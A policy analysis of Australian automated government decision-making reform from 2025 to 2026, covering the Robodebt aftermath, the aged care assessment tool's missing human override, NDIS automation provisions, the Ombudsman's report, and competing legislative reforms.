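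One option in the consultation paper is better suited to systemic error. It would require the person who authorises or controls a system to take reasonable steps to ensure that its decisions rest on grounds or information "on which an officer could have made that decision". Averaging fails that test, because an officer could not lawfully have established a debt from annual income data alone. The duty would also apply before anyone received a letter.

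*Submission to the Attorney-General Department consultation paper on ADM reform*, which appears to come from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), criticises the department for focusing on legislation and regulation while neglecting enforcement and accountability. It also calls for action on systemic problems as well as individual cases. The department's nine consultation questions support the criticism about enforcement, since they cover transparency, safeguards, exemptions and risk, but not who should investigate a breach or what should happen to an agency that commits one. The department had deferred the Royal Commission's proposal for a monitoring body, to be considered in light of the new framework.

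The HRLC had pointed towards an answer when Mejia-Canales recommended that Australia draw on a model law for facial recognition, published by the Human Technology Institute in 2022. The model law includes a well-resourced regulator and ways for people to obtain redress. He was writing about AI, but a regulator for all ADM would need the same things, along with access to an agency's legal advice. Robodebt began despite a warning to officials from their own lawyers, and they might also have disregarded a risk assessment that stayed inside the department.

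When someone finds an error in one case, the law could also require the agency to look for it in others. The department has proposed a duty to consider replacing a wrong decision, but it applies only to that decision. When a system applies fixed rules, the same fault affects every case with the same relevant facts, and the agency has the records to look for those cases. After the first tribunal ruling against averaging, a broader duty would have required the department to search for its other averaged debts and either correct them or appeal the ruling.

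## From consultation to competing reforms, August 2025 to December 2026

The Attorney-General's Department published a summary of the consultation in August 2025, seven months after it closed, but did not promise a law or set a date for one. That November, the government let a computer program make the final decision on how much home care older Australians receive. The resulting dispute did more than the consultation to bring legal safeguards back before Parliament.

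### The August 2025 summary

The Attorney-General's Department counted 41 public submissions, 20 responses to an online survey, eight roundtables and three smaller discussions. Participants included computer scientists, lawyers, state agencies, advocacy groups, businesses and members of the public.

They broadly agreed that agencies should tell people when and to what extent they use automated decision-making (ADM), explain the results clearly and inform people of their review rights. They also wanted checks before systems launch, regular audits and ways for a person to intervene, including by replacing a wrong decision. They accepted some secrecy for sensitive information, but would exempt agencies from safeguards only in exceptional circumstances, such as national security or law enforcement.

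The only figures on people's views come from the survey, where each respondent counts for 5 per cent. Eighteen of the 20 thought it very important to be able to ask for a review, and 17 felt the same about having a human who can fix errors. They disagreed more about how strict and how uniform the rules should be:

- Ten wanted stricter rules for computers than for human decision-makers, and eight wanted the same rules. Nobody wanted looser ones.
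- Eleven would let agencies adapt the rules to their own needs, while seven wanted one set of rules for every agency.

The second split counts somewhat against the "consistent" framework that the Royal Commission recommended, though 20 volunteers are far too few to settle the question. The summary also does not show which groups held which views, so readers cannot tell how many shared the technology industry's opposition to publishing algorithms.

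### How the aged care tool sets funding

Support at Home, which began in November 2025, pays for care for older people in their own homes. A digital application called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) determines how much each person gets. Like Robodebt, it follows fixed rules, and the national audit office describes it as a "rules-based algorithm" in the ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*. An assessment works as follows:

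1. A trained assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers into the tool.
2. One algorithm turns the answers into a funding classification.
3. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the funding.
4. An official with delegated power issues the decision. The law gives the official no authority to replace the program's result, even if it seems clinically wrong.

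The Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes the case of the petitioner's partner, who has a brain tumour that affects balance and muscle strength and who depends on physiotherapy to keep walking. The partner was on level 3 of 4 under the old system. After a reassessment, the program chose level 3 of 8, which the petitioner calls "a fraction of the support". This is one family's account of what can happen when an assessor cannot act on what they see.

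The calculation itself may also be unreliable. According to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, the IAT combines 11 validated clinical tools, and their error rates compound. If each tool were right 95 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the chance that all 11 were right would be about 57 per cent (0.95 to the power of 11). The real figure could be higher or lower, and many small errors would not move a person to another funding level. But Open Forum also reported that no studies show how well these integrated assessments predict the services people go on to need, so nobody can say how often the final result is wrong.

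The government and its critics disagree about whether anyone tested the tool. Aged Care Guide, a website for people seeking care, reported that officials had told a Senate hearing the algorithm was never trialled before launch. The health department later cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and said it had used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the classification algorithm. Both accounts could be true, because the trials, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman pointed out, involved earlier versions of the tool under earlier legislation.

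The lack of an override was deliberate. Emails in the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show officials preparing points about it in mid-October 2025, about two weeks before the launch. According to the Change.org petition, the department warned the minister three days before the launch that assessors would not be able to override the tool.

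### Who can change the result

A person who disagrees with the result can ask for a review, which may take up to 90 days. But the reviewer cannot make a new decision either, as Kate Chaney (2026) explained in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*. The reviewer can only reassess the person and put the new answers into the same program. Chaney is an independent member of the House of Representatives, and her paper became the basis for a bill.

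This kind of review can correct a wrong answer on the form but not a fault in the formula. Aged Care Guide's figures on review outcomes are consistent with that limit. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, almost three in five of the cases they decided. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. If reviewers could only re-enter information, the changed decisions suggest that many of the original inputs were wrong, but they don't show whether the program weighs inputs properly.

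It is less clear what the Administrative Review Tribunal could order. In merits review, a tribunal normally has the same powers as the original decision-maker, so if the official cannot depart from the program's result, the tribunal probably cannot either.

Judicial review may not help much with the aged care tool. It ended Robodebt because income averaging had no basis in the Social Security Act, but in aged care the law gives officers no power to override the tool. The consultation proposed a test of whether an officer could have made the decision on the same grounds. The tool might pass easily, because an officer cannot lawfully reach a different answer.

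The Ombudsman began investigating complaints about the aged care tool in April 2026. The investigation did not initially cover the algorithm, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). In *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed the investigation and called for human oversight, transparency and review.

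The opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Senator Anne Ruston, introduced a bill to let assessors change a result they judged inaccurate. HelloCare (2026) reported in June that the bill would also require assessment notices to explain how the tool was used, and let everyone assessed since November 2025 seek reassessment. People who had never complained could therefore be reassessed, but only if they asked. According to the Change.org petition, the Senate has passed a bill to restore human decisions, presumably Ruston's, and the Government is blocking it.

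The Government's first concession, in early July, did not satisfy critics (SBS News, *'Damning admission'*, 2026). In September, in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), Chaney dismissed the Government's fix as covering only results that were "clearly incorrect". On 6 October the department published information about the classification algorithm.

The Ombudsman's report followed on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Public information did not adequately explain how answers produced results, and the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outside experts could use the newly released material to reproduce the results. The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or measure how often they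 were wrong.

The report also found that the department had not complied with Royal Commission recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. The criticism under 17.1 seems fair, because the department could have published plain-language explanations and its business rules without waiting for a new law. The criticism under 17.2 is harsher, because the whole government was responsible for setting up a monitoring body.

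The Ombudsman recommended legislation to let officials substitute a decision when the program's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. It defends standardisation as a way to share limited funding consistently and equitably. This is a serious argument, because two assessors with unlimited power to override the result could give very different support to people with the same needs. But the argument depends on the formula being right. Requiring written reasons for every override would limit the inconsistency, and a pattern of overrides would show where the formula fails.

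The government expects a review route for "exceptional circumstances" to begin in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the classification and priority algorithms, due in the first half of that year. In late November a Senate committee's interim report called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, noted that an override would not repair the software. It would help people whose assessor notices the problem, but others with the same needs could still get too little support.

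### Automation in the disability insurance bill

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with disability. In 2026 the government proposed a bill to restrain the scheme's cost. The bill also allowed automated decisions about access to the scheme and a person's support needs. Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and Sarah Sacher criticised these provisions in a June article for UTS (2026).

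The government spoke of automating "low-value, routine claims", and Santow and Sacher had little objection to that. But the bill expressly allowed the automation of decisions involving discretion and evaluative judgement. It required guidance on automation but did not specify what the guidance should contain, so the limits were left largely to the minister or agency head of the day.

Under the existing system, a more senior officer can review an important NDIS decision. For automated decisions, the bill replaced this internal review with a power for the agency's chief executive to intervene when they see fit. Santow and Sacher warned that in immigration, where a similar power replaces internal review, officials use it only in highly exceptional cases. The aged care route planned for January 2027 could also end up being used that rarely.

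An appeal might not produce a human decision either. In her March paper, Chaney wrote that in NDIS cases the tribunal could only tell the agency to reassess the person and run the program again, so someone could win an appeal and still get the same result.

The bill shows how weak informal standards are. In March 2026 the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026), which drafts federal legislation, advised officials that provisions on automated decisions should include transparency requirements and safeguards. It also described the usual clause, which avoids the problem in *Pintarich* by treating a computer's decision as that of a named official. But drafting guidance does not bind Parliament, and a bill can include that clause and still cut back review.

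On 17 August the bill was before the Senate and was expected to pass that week with the support of the opposition Coalition, according to SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026). The bill largely kept the cuts proposed in the May budget, which forecast savings of $37.8 billion over four years. In September, Chaney told Parliament that the government was introducing automated tools to determine eligibility and the level of support.

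### Three reforms compared

Existing rules do not constrain much of this automation. According to Chaney's paper, the government's policy on the responsible use of AI imposes mandatory requirements on agencies, but does not cover systems that do not use AI, such as the IAT. The Ombudsman's guide covers these systems, but it is voluntary.

In July 2026 the government listed a framework to better regulate ADM in federal agencies among its AI safety priorities. Pollock (2026), in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, reported that the Attorney-General would lead the work. The announcement created no duties for agencies or rights for the public. The government had already said in 2023 that it was committed to developing such a framework, so the announcement did little more than confirm that the work was still planned.

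Chaney introduced her Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026 on 7 September. Wright (2026) reported in *No more Robodebt* that it would implement both of the Royal Commission's recommendations on ADM. The parliamentary tracking site OPAX provides an automatically generated outline of the bill's provisions in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), and records no stage after the second reading debate opened that day. The Government has a majority in the House of Representatives, so the bill cannot pass there without government support.

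The third reform is already law. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require privacy policies to disclose automated decisions that are made using personal information and could significantly affect someone's rights or interests.

| | July 2026 announcement | Chaney's bill | Privacy Act duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | None until it leads to binding rules | None unless Parliament passes it | Binding from 10 December 2026 |
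| **Who must comply** | Federal agencies | Federal bodies taking significant automated action, with or without AI | Federal agencies and private organisations under the Privacy Act |
| **Transparency** | A general aim | Public register of systems, and notice to people affected | Privacy policies list the kinds of personal information used and the types of decisions made |
| **Explanation** | No specific right | A meaningful explanation of the decision | No explanation of individual decisions |
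| **Human review** | No specific right | A human must be able to override high-risk systems | None |
| **Appeal** | No specific right | Keeps existing avenues of review; the Ombudsman can also review and audit systems | No new appeal against the decision |

The privacy duty should at least reveal some systems that agencies have not disclosed. *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), on Kate Chaney's website, reports that at least 23 agencies were using automated decision-making, but only four explicitly said so on their websites. But a privacy policy could have stated that a program used Robodebt recipients' tax office data to raise debts and still omitted that it averaged their income.

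Chaney's bill would protect people much more, including through advance risk assessments and a general ban on automating discretionary judgements. Its effect on aged care would depend on whether the law classed the IAT as high-risk. Her paper lists complexity and minimal human oversight as signs of high risk, which suggests that the IAT should be classed that way.

Two details could weaken the bill. She insists in her paper that an external reviewer should be able to remake a high-risk decision by hand, but OPAX's outline mentions only preserving existing avenues of review. If the bill does no more than that, a tribunal might still have to send a case back to be decided by computer. The ban on automating discretion also has exceptions. If these include automation that another Act expressly permits, the bill might leave the NDIS provisions untouched.

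### The HRLC's petition for a Human Rights Act

The HRLC kept campaigning for its broader reform. With Amnesty International Australia, it organised a petition for a national Human Rights Act, which more than 50,000 people signed. The campaign presented the petition to MPs and senators from several parties on 20 August 2026, the same week that SBS News expected the disability bill to pass. *'Time for the government to act'* (Taylor, 2026) reports that 184 organisations supported the campaign.

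Such an Act could require officials to consider older people's rights before launching a tool like the IAT, and to justify the lack of an override. But the kind of Act the HRLC supports would not let courts strike down other legislation. If legislation clearly made the program's result final, a person who won a human rights case might still have to wait for Parliament to change the law.
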